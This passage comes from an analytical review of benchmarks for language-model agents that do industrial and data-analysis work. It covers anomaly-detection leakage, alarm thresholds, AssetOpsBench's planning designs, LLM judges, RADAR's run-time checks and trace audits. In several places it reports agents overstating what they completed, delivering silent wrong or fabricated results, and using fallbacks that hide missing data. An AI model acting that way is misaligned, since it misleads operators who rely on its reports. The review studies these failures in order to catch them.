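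The vertebral table provides a simple test for leakage, because two papers report results for what appears to be the same detector. Yu and colleagues give a one-class support vector machine an AUROC of 96.83% on this table, while Han and colleagues give it 37.99%, which is worse than guessing. The AUPRC figures also differ widely, at 91.94% and 10.94%, where guessing would give about 12.5%. Reversing the scores in Han and colleagues' test would raise the AUROC only to about 62%, so an inverted sign cannot explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain an AUROC gap of almost 59 percentage points. A test set of 30% of the table would contain about nine anomalies, and even with so few, the AUROC of a guessing detector has a standard error of only about 10 points.

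The two tests must therefore differ in some important way. Yu and colleagues label their baseline "SVC (One Class SVM)". In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, SVC is a different program, a classifier that learns from labelled examples of both classes. If they ran that program, the baseline was trained on examples of the anomalies it was supposed to discover. Alternatively, they may have trained a true one-class detector on normal rows only, whereas Han and colleagues left the anomalies in the training data. Removing the anomalies also requires labels, though many plants could approximate this by using data from a period when the machine was known to be healthy.

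ADBench's data preparation may also leak test rows into the training data. Han and colleagues expand tables with fewer than 1,000 rows to 1,000, so the 240 rows of the vertebral dataset must repeat. Drawing the 1,000 rows at random with replacement before setting aside 30% for testing would leave about 95% of the test rows with an exact copy in the training data. A classifier trained with labels could then score very well by memorizing those rows.

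DMAIC-IAD's 96.17% on the vertebral dataset is also far above 53.20%, the best result among the 14 detectors that Han and colleagues ran without labels. This doesn't prove that labels leaked in Yu and colleagues' test, but neither vertebral score should count as evidence that a method can find faults without labels until someone reruns both methods on a published split.

### Choosing a threshold when faults are rare

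AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an engineer cannot use it to decide where to put the alarm threshold or to predict how many alarms there will be.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 time windows, of which 5 contain a fault. At its chosen threshold it detects 90% of faulty windows and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones. On average, it will raise 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,995, or about 100, false ones. Only about 4% of its alarms are real. With one-minute windows, 10,000 windows last about a week, so operators would get about 14 false alarms a day, fewer if neighbouring ones merge. (Someone has to check each of them, which is a cost in itself.)

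The same detector looks very different on data with more anomalies. The table applies its two rates to 10,000 windows at three levels:

| Share of faulty windows | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, as in the example | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 12.5%, as in vertebral | 1,125 | 88 | 93% |
| 45%, as in the SWaT sample in *Ti-iLSTM* | 4,050 | 55 | 99% |

Approximating the ROC curve with straight lines through this one setting gives an AUROC of about 0.945 in all three rows. An engineer who read only the test report could reasonably expect nearly every alarm to be real.

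For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045%, or one in every 2,200 normal windows. A plant can look for a suitable threshold by running the detector on a long healthy period and counting how often the score exceeds each candidate value. At such a low rate, the plant would need about 22,000 normal windows to see ten false alarms. Raising the threshold will usually also make the detector miss some faults it would have caught, and the plant can count these only with data that contains known faults.

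### Testing on the plant's own later data

Engineers can start from the number of alarms plant staff can handle, say five a week for a group of pumps. They train the detector on records up to a certain date, set the threshold to give five alarms a week on a separate healthy period before that date, and then leave both the detector and the threshold unchanged. They run the detector on the following months and count the alarms, treating a continuous run of flagged windows as one. A count above the limit is already a useful result.

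For each fault that maintenance staff confirmed in those months, the engineers record whether an alarm came and how long after the fault began. The limit on alarms matters when comparing detectors because almost any detector can miss fewer faults by raising more alarms. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats timeliness and the effort of human checking as separate purposes of evaluation. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes a version of point adjustment that counts a fault as detected only if an alarm comes within a fixed number of steps after the fault starts. A plant could set that number to match the time its operators need to act.

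Maintenance records often give the day someone found a fault rather than the day it began. Where the start is unknown, engineers can measure how much warning the alarm gave before the repair or breakdown. They should keep the later records away from the agent while it chooses a method, or the test data will leak as it does with a public benchmark.

Rare faults also mean small samples. If a detector catches all five faults in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, assuming independent faults). Pooling data from several years or similar pumps narrows that range. Reporting "five of five" rather than "100%" shows the sample size.

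## AssetOpsBench: planning everything first compared with deciding step by step

DMAIC-IAD gained a lot from ranking its plans, but every version of it fixed the plan before running anything. AssetOpsBench tested the same language models both when they planned everything first and when they decided step by step. Patel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, spent 18 months developing the benchmark's 141 tasks with reliability engineers, whose job is to keep machines from failing.

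The data come from four chillers, which cool water, and two air handlers, which supply cooled air, in a data centre. They include 2.3 million sensor readings at fifteen-minute intervals, 53 records of how the machines can fail, and about 4,200 maintenance work orders from 11 years. Patel and colleagues kept the gaps and flat stretches in the readings, because a flat stretch often just means that a machine was off. The agents work on stored data inside a software container, so they cannot affect the real equipment.

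Four specialist agents divide the work. The first fetches sensor data, and the second links each type of failure to the sensors that could reveal it. The third runs forecasts and anomaly detection with a pretrained time-series model, and the fourth writes code to analyse work orders. Of the 141 tasks, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several.

### A forecast for a chiller that was off

Task 507 is a request to forecast the energy use of Chiller 9, which was off, for the week of 27 April 2020. The agent has to work out that "energy use" means the power input sensor, fetch that sensor's history and notice that the readings are 0.0 from 20 to 25 April, which rules out a forecast. A forecasting model given those six days of zeros would probably return a week of zeros, in the same format as any other forecast.

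In task 511, which is worded almost identically, the agent has to forecast Chiller 9's energy use for "next week" from data for the week of 27 April, but here the expected answer is a finished forecast. This suggests that the chiller was running again by then, in which case a forecast of zero in task 507 would have been wrong as well as unsupported. An agent has to check the readings to find out which of the two requests it can fulfil, because the wording doesn't show it.

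The expected answer for task 511 is also flawed because it requires the agent to confirm that it recovered from initial errors in the analysis. This requirement seems to describe one particular run, and a strict grader could mark down an agent that made no errors.

### Two ways to coordinate the same specialists

In the step-by-step design, which Patel and colleagues call Agent-As-Tool, the supervising agent calls the specialists one at a time. It may still not see the zeros in task 507. In a published example, the data specialist replies with the number of readings and the location of a file, but not the readings. The supervisor has a tool for opening such files but may not use it.

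The same example shows why it helps to read each reply. The supervisor requests three hours of data from July 2016, but the reply gives start and end dates in March and April 2025. This may be an error made in preparing the example for publication. If it happened in a real run, a supervisor could detect the mismatch and repeat the request.

In the plan-then-execute design, the planner gives each step a task, a specialist, a list of the earlier steps it depends on and an expected output. A reviewer, also a language model, checks the plan for missing steps and steps in the wrong order before anything runs. An orchestrator then hands each step to its specialist, and a summariser writes the final answer. For task 507, a sensible plan would be to find the power sensor, download its history and forecast the next week. The reviewer would have no reason to reject this plan, because the problem lies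 in data that no agent has looked at yet.

The designs differ in when the coordinator makes its decisions, but at least three of the four specialists work step by step in both. The forecasting specialist could therefore notice the zeros under a fixed plan too. However, the plan would contain no step for dealing with them, and the specialist's objection would reach the final answer only if the summariser included it.

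### The drop from 65% to 46%

Patel and colleagues tested seven models, none newer than 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest completion rate with the step-by-step design, at 65%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tied for the highest with plan-then-execute, at 46%. GPT-4.1 completed only 38% of tasks with plan-then-execute, about 38 fewer tasks than with the step-by-step design. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. Maverick's drop was smaller, from 59% with step-by-step to 46% with plan-then-execute.

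Deciding step by step is not enough on its own, however. Patel and colleagues also gave Maverick all the specialists' tools at once and had it work step by step as a single agent. It completed 27% of the tasks, compared with 46% with specialists and a fixed plan. With this model, dividing the work among specialists seems to have mattered at least as much as when decisions were made.

Removing the worked examples from the agents' instructions also cut GPT-4.1's average score from 80% to 33% on 65 single-specialist tasks, a larger drop than changing the design caused. The planner's published instructions contain a blank template for a plan but no worked example of a good one, so part of the gap between the designs may come from the prompt.

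### Do errors cascade?

Patel and colleagues suggest that planning ahead lets an early mistake affect later steps without giving the agent a chance to change course. This is plausible, and task 507 shows how it could happen. If this were the main cause, long plans should do worst. The table gives the average number of steps and run time per task for four of the models, calculated here by combining the published averages for single-specialist and multi-specialist tasks.

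| Model | Steps, step by step | Seconds | Steps, fixed plan | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 138 | 2.7 | 119 |
| Mistral Large | 5.0 | 330 | 2.8 | 194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 125 | 4.0 | 383 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.0 | 116 | 6.6 | 378 |

GPT-4.1 had the fewest steps under a fixed plan and the sharpest fall in completion. If errors were independent, completing 65% of tasks in 6.1 steps when deciding step by step would mean that each step succeeded about 93% of the time. Completing 38% in 2.7 steps under a fixed plan would mean about 70%. Each planned step must have failed much more often, since a shorter chain gives small errors fewer chances to add up.

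One possible reason is that the planner assigns more work to each step. GPT-4.1's planned steps took about 44 seconds each, compared with 23 seconds for the supervisor's. But specialists that struggle with vague instructions would also take longer, so the averages don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Patel and colleagues instead infer that the planners tend to over-plan simple tasks, because they used about as many steps for single-specialist tasks as for the others. But the step-by-step supervisor running on GPT-4.1 also used similar numbers of steps for the two groups, 6.0 for one and 6.4 for the other. The planners' average of fewer than three steps could equally mean that they planned too little for the hard tasks.

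The loss is also probably too large to be explained entirely by errors cascading from one specialist to the next. GPT-4.1 lost about 38 tasks, and only 42 tasks need more than one specialist. Cascades could explain the whole loss only if the supervisor solved nearly all of those 42 and the fixed plan solved almost none. Many of the lost tasks probably needed a single specialist, where an error can spread only between that specialist's own steps.

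Run times don't show whether early errors cause the later failures. Planning ahead saved GPT-4.1 a little time but made Maverick take three times as long, even with slightly fewer steps. A direct test would take failed plan-then-execute runs, correct the first wrong result by hand and run the rest of the plan again. If most runs then succeeded, the early errors were causing the failures. If most still failed, the plans or the individual steps would be at fault.

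### What went wrong in 881 traces

The published failure analysis covers only the step-by-step design, so it cannot confirm the cascade either. Patel and colleagues sorted the failures in 881 traces using an existing list of 14 types, and the most common source was system design. They also let an automated procedure add up to two new types of failure per trace. This procedure identified 160 cases of poor error recovery, 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed, and 110 cases of superfluous or ambiguous output.

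AssetOpsBench reports the 122 overstatements as 23.8%. That percentage fits a total of about 513 newly found failures, not all 881 traces, of which 122 would be 13.8%. Poor error recovery would make up about 31% of those failures. Because an automated procedure assigned the labels, the counts are best treated as rough.

Overstated completion is more dangerous in a plant than poor error recovery. If an agent claims to have finished a forecast for Chiller 9 or run a check when it hasn't, the reader has no reason to look for an error. Poor error recovery is more surprising, because the chance to recover is the main advantage of working step by step. A supervisor agent that receives an error message can still repeat the same call or give up.

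Tool failures were concentrated in a few tools, including the file reader and the anomaly detector, to which agents passed invalid or invented inputs. Code that agents wrote failed more often than calls to ready-made tools. This may partly explain why smaller models did so badly on work orders, the only area where the specialist agent writes code. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B completed 18 of 22 tasks on failure types but only 2 of 36 on work orders.

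### Letting specialists ask questions

Agents failed to ask for clarification, one of the 14 known types of failure, about 10% of the time. Patel and colleagues changed the step-by-step design so that a specialist could ask the supervisor a question at any point. When they reran the whole benchmark with Maverick, its completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, about ten more tasks.

This change is easy to make and has a useful effect, though the strength of the evidence for that effect depends on how many tasks got worse. If 20 tasks improved and 10 got worse, for example, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Patel and colleagues point out that Maverick's new score surpasses GPT-4.1's, but Maverick had the change and GPT-4.1 did not.

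The questions go to another language model, the supervisor, which has only the information in the user's request and the earlier replies. If an engineer writes "the cooling-water pump" and the plant has two, the supervisor can only guess which one is meant, unless it can forward the question to the engineer.

### From chillers to other machines

Patel and colleagues also tried the step-by-step design on 162 further tasks, which they have not released. It was near perfect on 42 tasks from a dataset in production use, but completed only 4 of 15 tasks (26.7%) about faults in a metro train's compressor. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 8% to 55%, but even the upper end is well below the production result. The production tasks came from a live deployment where a domain expert had already confirmed more than 90% correctness, so that result probably reflects what the system can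 do after people have adapted it to one job.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread on the benchmark PHMForge, where the pass rate was 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors, although the tasks had the same format. A completion rate for one kind of machine is therefore a poor estimate for another, and a plant would need to test on its own equipment.

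### A judge that also competes

All these completion rates depend on the LLM judge, which gives separate true-or-false verdicts on task completion, data retrieval and the correctness of the result. Patel and colleagues ran the judge five times per trace and averaged the verdicts. The verdicts agreed about 97% of the time, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is correct.

To check whether it was right, they compared verdicts with those of four domain experts on a sample of 40 tasks. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

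κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. As the judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts in 69% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. Maverick did substantially better, and Patel and colleagues chose it as the judge. They report kappas for Maverick of 0.62 for task completion, 0.79 for data retrieval and 0.71 for checking the result.

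It isn't clear whose agreement these three figures measure. One passage presents them as agreement among the experts, in which case the paper doesn't report how well Maverick matched them. But the appendix describes four forms with ten samples each and six questions per sample, for a total of 240 data points, which is exactly one answer per question. If each sample had only one expert, the experts could not have been compared with each other, and the kappas must measure the judge's agreement with them. The raw agreement for data retrieval, 90.48%, is also hard to reconcile with 40 samples, because it matches 38 of 42 or 19 of 21 but no whole number out of 40.

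If the kappa of 0.62 does describe the judge, and chance agreement is about half, the judge and the experts would disagree on about one task in five. With 40 tasks, the 95% interval around that kappa would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.85.

Errors of this size do not necessarily undermine the comparison of designs. If the judge made random mistakes at the same rate for both, they would shrink the measured gap, so the true gap would be larger than 27 points for GPT-4.1. A bias against one design would be more serious. The expected answer for task 507 requires the response to name the sensor and describe the retrieval, and a summariser working at the end of a fixed plan could easily omit these details. The judge might then fail a run that reached the right conclusion. Having people grade a sample of runs from each design would show whether this happened.

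Maverick graded every model's runs, including its own. Models may give higher grades to answers that resemble their own, which is a reason for caution about the ranking and the claim that Maverick overtook GPT-4.1. It is a weaker objection to the gap between designs, because Maverick graded its own runs under both designs and its score still fell from 59% to 46%. It also graded GPT-4.1 above itself in the step-by-step test.

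Other judges have similar limits. On 30 PHMForge tasks, the agreement score for an LLM judge was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues recommend that every leaderboard include at least one check that does not depend on a language model. For task 507, a short script could test whether the agent had made a forecast from all-zero readings.

### Later results

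Newer models have not yet had the same test. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), which rebuilt the benchmark's data as a knowledge graph, reports that GPT-4.1's 65% was still the top score on the published leaderboard in May 2026. The original researchers scored GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on how closely their plans resembled reference plans in wording and meaning. GPT-5 came ninth of eleven, behind a small Mistral model, probably more because of how it words a plan than how well the plan would work.

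A public competition on the benchmark attracted 149 teams, but it did not compare the two designs either. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes two tracks, both built on plan-then-execute and restricted to Llama 3 70B. Teams improved the planning in one track, with the execution fixed, and the execution in the other, with the planning method fixed. Each track had 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones.

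The best public planning score was 72.73%, or 8 of 11 tasks. A submission that matched the organisers' starter template also reached this score. Much longer prompts therefore brought no visible gain on the public tasks. Planning scores were on average 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones. For execution, public and hidden scores had a correlation of −0.13 across 13 teams, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a test of 11 tasks, each task is worth about nine points, so a real difference between two teams could easily go undetected.

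The execution track is still informative because its leading entries kept the basic architecture and added guardrails that cleaned up poor outputs, controlled what information passed between steps and switched to alternatives when a step failed. These guardrails gave a fixed plan some ability to react. The most common kind of entry, 29% of the execution code that the organisers analysed, caught a certain type of error and continued with partial results. This may raise a completion score, but it is risky in a plant. Without the fallback, the program would have stopped and someone would have known that data were missing. With it, the program may return a less reliable answer and give no other sign of the error.

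*Beyond Static Leaderboards* provides more direct evidence from fourteen follow-up studies. Most are unpublished reports, many of them student projects, and each measured its gains against its own baseline. In one study, a supervisor with specialists completed about 30% more than plain plan-then-execute in multi-turn conversations. The supervisor also reused results from earlier turns, which may account for some of the gain.

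In another study, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues tested agents on power transformers with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A plan-then-execute agent with added verification and self-questioning had a pass rate of 55.5%, compared with 43.2% for the baseline. They describe the baseline in two ways. Their text implies that it was an ordinary plan-then-execute agent, in which case the added checks improved planning. Their table labels it "AT-I", with direct access to tools. If "AT" stands for agent-as-tool, the plan-then-execute agent with checks beat a step-by-step agent, reversing the original ranking.

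A third study replaced one fixed decision with one that depended on an intermediate result. The agent skipped a resource-intensive time-series tool when an earlier step had already given a sufficiently confident answer. The share of fully correct runs rose from 13.0% to 30.4%, and the share with the right sequence of agents from 6.5% to 88.9%. The starting point was very weak, so better systems may not improve as much.

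On 40 tasks, giving the planner more time to reason raised completion by 16 points and cut the rate of invented content from 12% to 5%, but did not change the correctness of the agent sequence. The planner apparently chose the same agents in the same order and gave them clearer instructions, which supports the idea that GPT-4.1's plans failed within individual steps.

*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a general benchmark of tool use. Step-by-step agents had usually scored highest because they could recover by trial and error. Planning agents chose tools and inputs more accurately once they had a strong world model, a model that predicts an action's effects before the agent takes it.

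The gap persisted in the one follow-up that compared a plain fixed plan directly with a supervisor, but plans with checks may have closed it. None of these studies ran both designs on the original 141 tasks with a 2026 frontier model. Such a test should include a third design, in which the agent writes a plan, inspects the data and can then revise the plan before continuing. In task 507, one revision after the download would be enough for the agent to report that the chiller was off instead of making a forecast.

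## RADAR and trace audits: finding analyses that run but are wrong

DS-STAR, an agent that analyses collections of mixed files, checks its plan repeatedly as it works but can still miss its own errors. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 DS-STAR runs that scored zero across three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.

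The three benchmarks contain 1,054 tasks, so DS-STAR made a silent error on about 38% of all tasks. KramaBench has 104 tasks on scientific and legal files, including astronomy and wildfire data. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data preparation, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and DABStep has 450 on financial data. None of the three focuses on industrial sensors, so these error rates are not estimates of the error rate at a plant.

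### Why repeated checking missed the errors

DS-STAR first describes the available files. It then verifies its plan over several rounds, using the code it has written and the results. Systems of this type rely largely on a language model to judge whether the analysis is sound.

Yan and colleagues give two examples of errors that agents miss. In one, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. Its code didn't specify which rows belonged together, so it paired every entry in the first ranking with every entry in the second and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In the other, an agent joined two tables with an operation that keeps only matching rows, which dropped one year of data.

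Both programs ran normally. A model reviewing the first one sees valid code and a well-formed table, and can spot the error only if it has kept track of the fact that each ranking had five rows. To spot the second error, it needs the years the files covered. Yan and colleagues argue that agents lose this kind of information because they work from summaries and keep only part of what they saw from one step to the next. If a summary leaves out a year, a reviewer working from the same summary is unlikely to notice the omission. This explanation is plausible, but Yan and colleagues did not trace each of the 405 errors to this cause.

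### What RADAR records before the analysis

Yan and colleagues responded by building RADAR, a system that keeps details a summary would lose and compares the agent's actions with them. A language model still interprets the question, chooses the files and writes the code.

RADAR profiles every file before it receives any questions. A table's profile lists its columns and typical values, and each sheet of a workbook has its own entry. The profile also records whether RADAR inspected everything or stopped at a limit. RADAR groups related files, such as one file per year, so that the agent can consider them together.

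When a question arrives, a language model breaks it into the separate pieces of information it requires. For each piece, a keyword search ranks the groups several times, once for each field (file names, column names and so on). RADAR then combines the rankings:

score(g) = Σ 1 / (κ + rank_f(g)), summed over the fields f

Here rank_f(g) is the position of group g in the ranking for field f, and κ is a positive constant. If κ is 10, a group that comes third in two fields scores 2/13, or about 0.15, while a group that comes first in one field and fortieth in the other scores about 0.11. The formula therefore favours groups that match the question in several fields.

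A language model picks from the best candidate groups of files, and RADAR extracts the relevant rows and passages, each with its file and position. RADAR also reports what it left out because of size limits. Every file in the chosen groups stays available, even if the extract includes nothing from it.

The checks RADAR can make later depend on the record of how much of the data each output covers. If a 20-row preview shows no readings from pump 3, the rest of the table may still contain some, but if a complete list of pumps omits pump 3, a query for it is a mistake.

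### The conditions RADAR checks at run time

The agent can use eight types of operation, including loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query and submitting an answer. It writes queries in SQL and can run Python code. The agent must name the input tables for each query. RADAR stores those names with the query and a description of the result, including its columns and number of rows.

Before a query runs, fixed rules compare it with these records. One rule rejects column names that appear neither in the input tables nor in the query's own definitions. Another stops a query that combines two multi-row tables without a pairing condition, unless the agent explicitly requests every combination. This rule caught the 25-row table, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

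A third rule concerns filters on text values, and it applies only when RADAR has a complete list of the values in that column:

complete if 0 < d ≤ τ and the list holds exactly d values, all different

Here d is the number of distinct values in the column, ignoring blanks, and τ is the maximum number of values RADAR will list. If the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two valid names. If RADAR doesn't have a complete list, it skips the check and runs the query.

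When a rule rejects a query, RADAR sends the agent a description of the conflict, the evidence for it and hints for a revision. The agent's new version goes through the same checks. An odd result may still be correct, so if a query returns no rows, for example, RADAR inspects the filter values and the columns that link the tables, then leaves the agent to decide whether the empty result is right. When a query crashes, a language model may attempt a limited repair. RADAR discards the repaired query if it uses different data sources from the original, and keeps both versions in the trace.

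These rules are part of RADAR's software, so the agent does not write its own checks for each question. Yan and colleagues presumably wrote the rules, but they do not say so or explain how they chose them. If they based the rules on errors from the same three benchmarks, the rules may catch fewer errors elsewhere.

Suppose a plant's database lists its two cooling-water pumps as CWP-01 and CWP-02. RADAR would reject a query for "CWP-1" and list the valid names. It would accept a query for CWP-02, the standby pump, even if the engineer had asked about CWP-01, because both names exist. Only the agent sees RADAR's errors. If no rule applies, or the agent wrongly accepts an odd result, the engineer receives an ordinary-looking answer and has to read the trace to find the problem.

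### How far silent errors fell

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR and six other agents with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over the 1,054 tasks, silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR. Non-deliveries, where the agent produces no substantive result, fell from 84 to 24. An agent could reduce silent errors by refusing more tasks, so the drop in both is good evidence of a real improvement.

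RADAR seems to have turned most of the avoided errors into better answers rather than warnings. With RADAR, 176 more tasks ended in neither a silent error nor a non-delivery, and benchmark scores rose by the equivalent of about 145 fully correct tasks. RADAR was also faster and cheaper than DS-STAR on KramaBench. It took 89 seconds per task and cost $1.16 for the whole set, compared with 307 seconds and $3.47 for DS-STAR.

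But the improvement varies widely by type of error. The table below gives approximate counts, calculated here from the published rates among delivered results.

| Type of silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 171 | 161 |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad join | 120 | 38 |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output or fabricated data | 114 | 90 |

Transformation errors account for about 82 of the 116 silent errors that disappeared. This is expected, since the rules can compare a join with its input tables. Scope errors barely fell and now make up more than half of the total. They include the mistakes that seem most likely in a plant, such as analysing the wrong machine or the wrong period.

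About 27% of tasks still end in a silent error, and the share of flawed answers is probably higher because the audit covers only runs that scored zero, while some tasks give partial credit for partly wrong answers. RADAR earned only about 55% of the available points. The labels are also somewhat uncertain because Yan and colleagues do not say who sorted the errors or whether those people knew which system had produced each run.

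### What each part of RADAR contributes

Yan and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. One kept the checks but gave the agent only basic file information at the start, with no rows or passages. The other kept the evidence but switched off the checks, the feedback and the automatic repairs.

| System | Silent errors | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RADAR | 289 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
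| Without initial evidence | 409 | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
| Without run-time checks | 377 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| DS-STAR | 405 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 32.9 |

Both parts matter, but removing the evidence hurt performance more overall. A run-time check cannot detect that an agent is using the wrong file if that file has valid columns and values. The checks mattered more on DABStep, whose tasks take several dependent steps. The second version lacked query rejection, advice and repairs, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

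The version without initial evidence scored well above DS-STAR on all three benchmarks but made slightly more silent errors. It probably finished some tasks on which DS-STAR delivered nothing, getting some right and others wrong. A plant that chose the higher-scoring system would get more correct analyses but no fewer silent errors.

The gain also depends on the model. On KramaBench, RADAR beat DS-STAR by 24 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 21 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 10 with the older GPT-4.1 mini. A weaker model may be less able to use the feedback. Another possible reason for the difference is that the newer models may have seen the benchmarks in training, a concern that led Yan and colleagues to include the older model. They published the full audit of silent errors only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

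### Errors that begin in the plan

Scope errors are hard to catch because a query can be valid and still cover the wrong data. Finding the right files is only a small part of the problem. When Yan and colleagues gave RADAR the correct files for each KramaBench task, its score rose only from 72.3 to 74.7. Many of the remaining errors probably come from how the agent uses the files, including which rows it selects and how it defines a quantity.

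*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations that fit these errors. It surveys "workflow harnesses", the control structures that govern how an agent reads data, plans, acts, verifies and repairs its work. It reports no measurements of its own, so it doesn't show how common each problem is.

The first explanation is that agents do not record their uncertainty. An agent may be only fairly confident that a column holds the quantity it needs, but its query just names the column, and every later step treats the guess as settled. The second explanation is that agents often guess what a vague request means when they should ask. Both habits produce valid queries, so neither causes an error message.

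Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe an error of this kind in *DAComp*, a benchmark of 210 business-data tasks, 100 of them open-ended analyses. In one task, the agent had to select records by education requirement. It correctly filtered the table's column for this requirement, but its plan left out two steps that the scoring guide required: searching the text of the job descriptions for further matching records, then filtering those results in more detail.

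The result was a biased sample, and Lei and colleagues judged that it invalidated everything that followed. An average of those records could be calculated correctly and still describe the wrong group. Nobody has run RADAR on this task, but none of the rules described above would reject the filter, because the column and the value both exist. RADAR's search for evidence might have helped by showing the agent relevant passages from the job descriptions.

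A plant could make the same mistake by counting a pump's past failures from the fault-code field in its work orders. Technicians often describe a fault only in the free-text notes, so the count would be too low. Someone who knows how the records are kept would notice this from the plan, probably more easily than from the finished number.

Lei and colleagues attribute about 21% of failures in DAComp's open-ended tasks to planning, 59% to execution and calculation, and 20% to interpretation. These shares don't measure how much harm each type of error does. They also can't be compared directly with RADAR's categories, because an agent can select the wrong data during either planning or execution.

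The data-engineering part of DAComp gives better evidence than AssetOpsBench on whether errors cascade. In these tasks, the agent builds a pipeline of many connected tables. Lei and colleagues scored each table twice, first with correct inputs from the earlier steps and then with the agent's own inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 62 out of 100 with correct inputs and 31 with its own. In the second scoring, a table gets no credit if anything before it is wrong, so part of the drop comes from the scoring rule.

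Their breakdown of calculation errors is more direct. When GPT-5 built a pipeline from scratch, about 30% of its tables had calculation errors inherited from earlier steps and 10% had errors of their own. When it modified an existing pipeline, the shares were 15% and 14%. Cascading errors therefore seem to be a serious problem when an agent builds everything itself, and a smaller one when much of the pipeline already works. So a plant could give the agent tested steps for loading and cleaning data.

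Zhou and colleagues describe a system called CausalFlow that traces a cascade back to its source by changing individual steps in a failed run and observing how the outcome changes. This can show which step to repair, but only after someone knows that the run failed.

### Right answers from doubtful computations

Checking the final answer can also miss a bad computation. Suppose an engineer asks which pump had the highest average vibration last month while running. An agent that averages over all hours, including those when the pumps were off, may still name the right pump. If that pump is off for two weeks the next month, the same computation could wrongly name another.

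Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose auditing an agent's computation as well as its answer. They set seven conditions for a trace. It should record what the agent decided to compute, contain something that can run, and refer only to tables and columns that exist. The operations should match the request, a rerun on the same data should give the same result, and the final answer should follow from that result. A reviewer should also be able to inspect the whole trace.

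To make this practical, they ask the agent for an "execution contract", a short structured record of the tables, filters, groupings and calculations it intends to use. Software can then compare the contract with the query and stop an answer if the two conflict, for instance if the contract excludes trial accounts but the query includes them.

The test used 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark of questions about databases, and one model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The model answered each question under three sets of instructions: write the query directly, write it after a short summary of the planned operations, and write it after a contract. Each question came with a reference query that gives the right answer. The checker broke the model's query and this reference into operations and flagged critical differences, such as a missing filter, a wrong join or a sum in place of an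 average.

The checker therefore compares the agent's query with a known correct query, used in place of the request. A plant has no such reference for a new question. It can still compare the query with the contract, but the agent writes both. If the agent has misunderstood which pump the engineer means, the query and contract will match but both be wrong.

| Instructions | Queries that ran | Right answers | Right answers that failed the trace check | Wrong answers that passed it |
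|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query directly | 84 | 20 | 11 (55.0%) | 30 |
| Summary first | 83 | 22 | 13 (59.1%) | 34 |
| Contract first | 82 | 24 | 11 (45.8%) | 27 |

The last column is calculated from the published totals. Roughly half of the right answers came from computations that failed the check. These shares are uncertain because there were so few right answers. The 95% interval for the contract version runs from 26% to 67%, so the results do not show that contracts help.

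Dutta and Moharir say that their figure mixes real errors with cases the checker could not verify, so it does not show that half of the right answers were lucky. SQL usually allows several correct ways to compute the same thing, and the checker flags any query it cannot show to be equivalent to the reference.

The checker also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the queries that ran, 31 of the 122 that passed the check gave the right answer (25%), compared with 35 of the 127 that failed it (28%). Some of the wrong answers that passed may reflect another reasonable reading of the question, but the checker probably also missed real errors. Auditing the computation is still a good idea, but this version is too unreliable to decide whether an engineer should see an answer.

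In the same test, when the model wrote the query directly, 84 of 100 queries ran and 20 gave the right answer, so 64 questions ended with a query that ran but returned the wrong result. This happened on 61 and 58 questions with the other two versions. Dutta and Moharir deliberately used a simple setup that is much less accurate than systems built for this benchmark, so the results show how far execution success can exceed accuracy but are weak evidence of how the best current agents perform.

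Dutta and Moharir also recommend that an agent normally commit to a computation before it sees the data values, because it might otherwise adjust a vague plan to fit the result. They did not test this, and they make an exception for tasks such as outlier detection, where the method depends on the values. Sensor data need the same exception, as the switched-off chiller in AssetOpsBench showed. The agent should still record any change to its contract and the reason for it.

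### Checks that would carry over to sensor data

All of these experiments used business, scientific or general database records, so none of them measures how well such checks work in a plant. The basic method should still transfer. Software records what the agent requested, measures what it received and compares the two. Four comparisons would cover many of the silent errors in the pump example:

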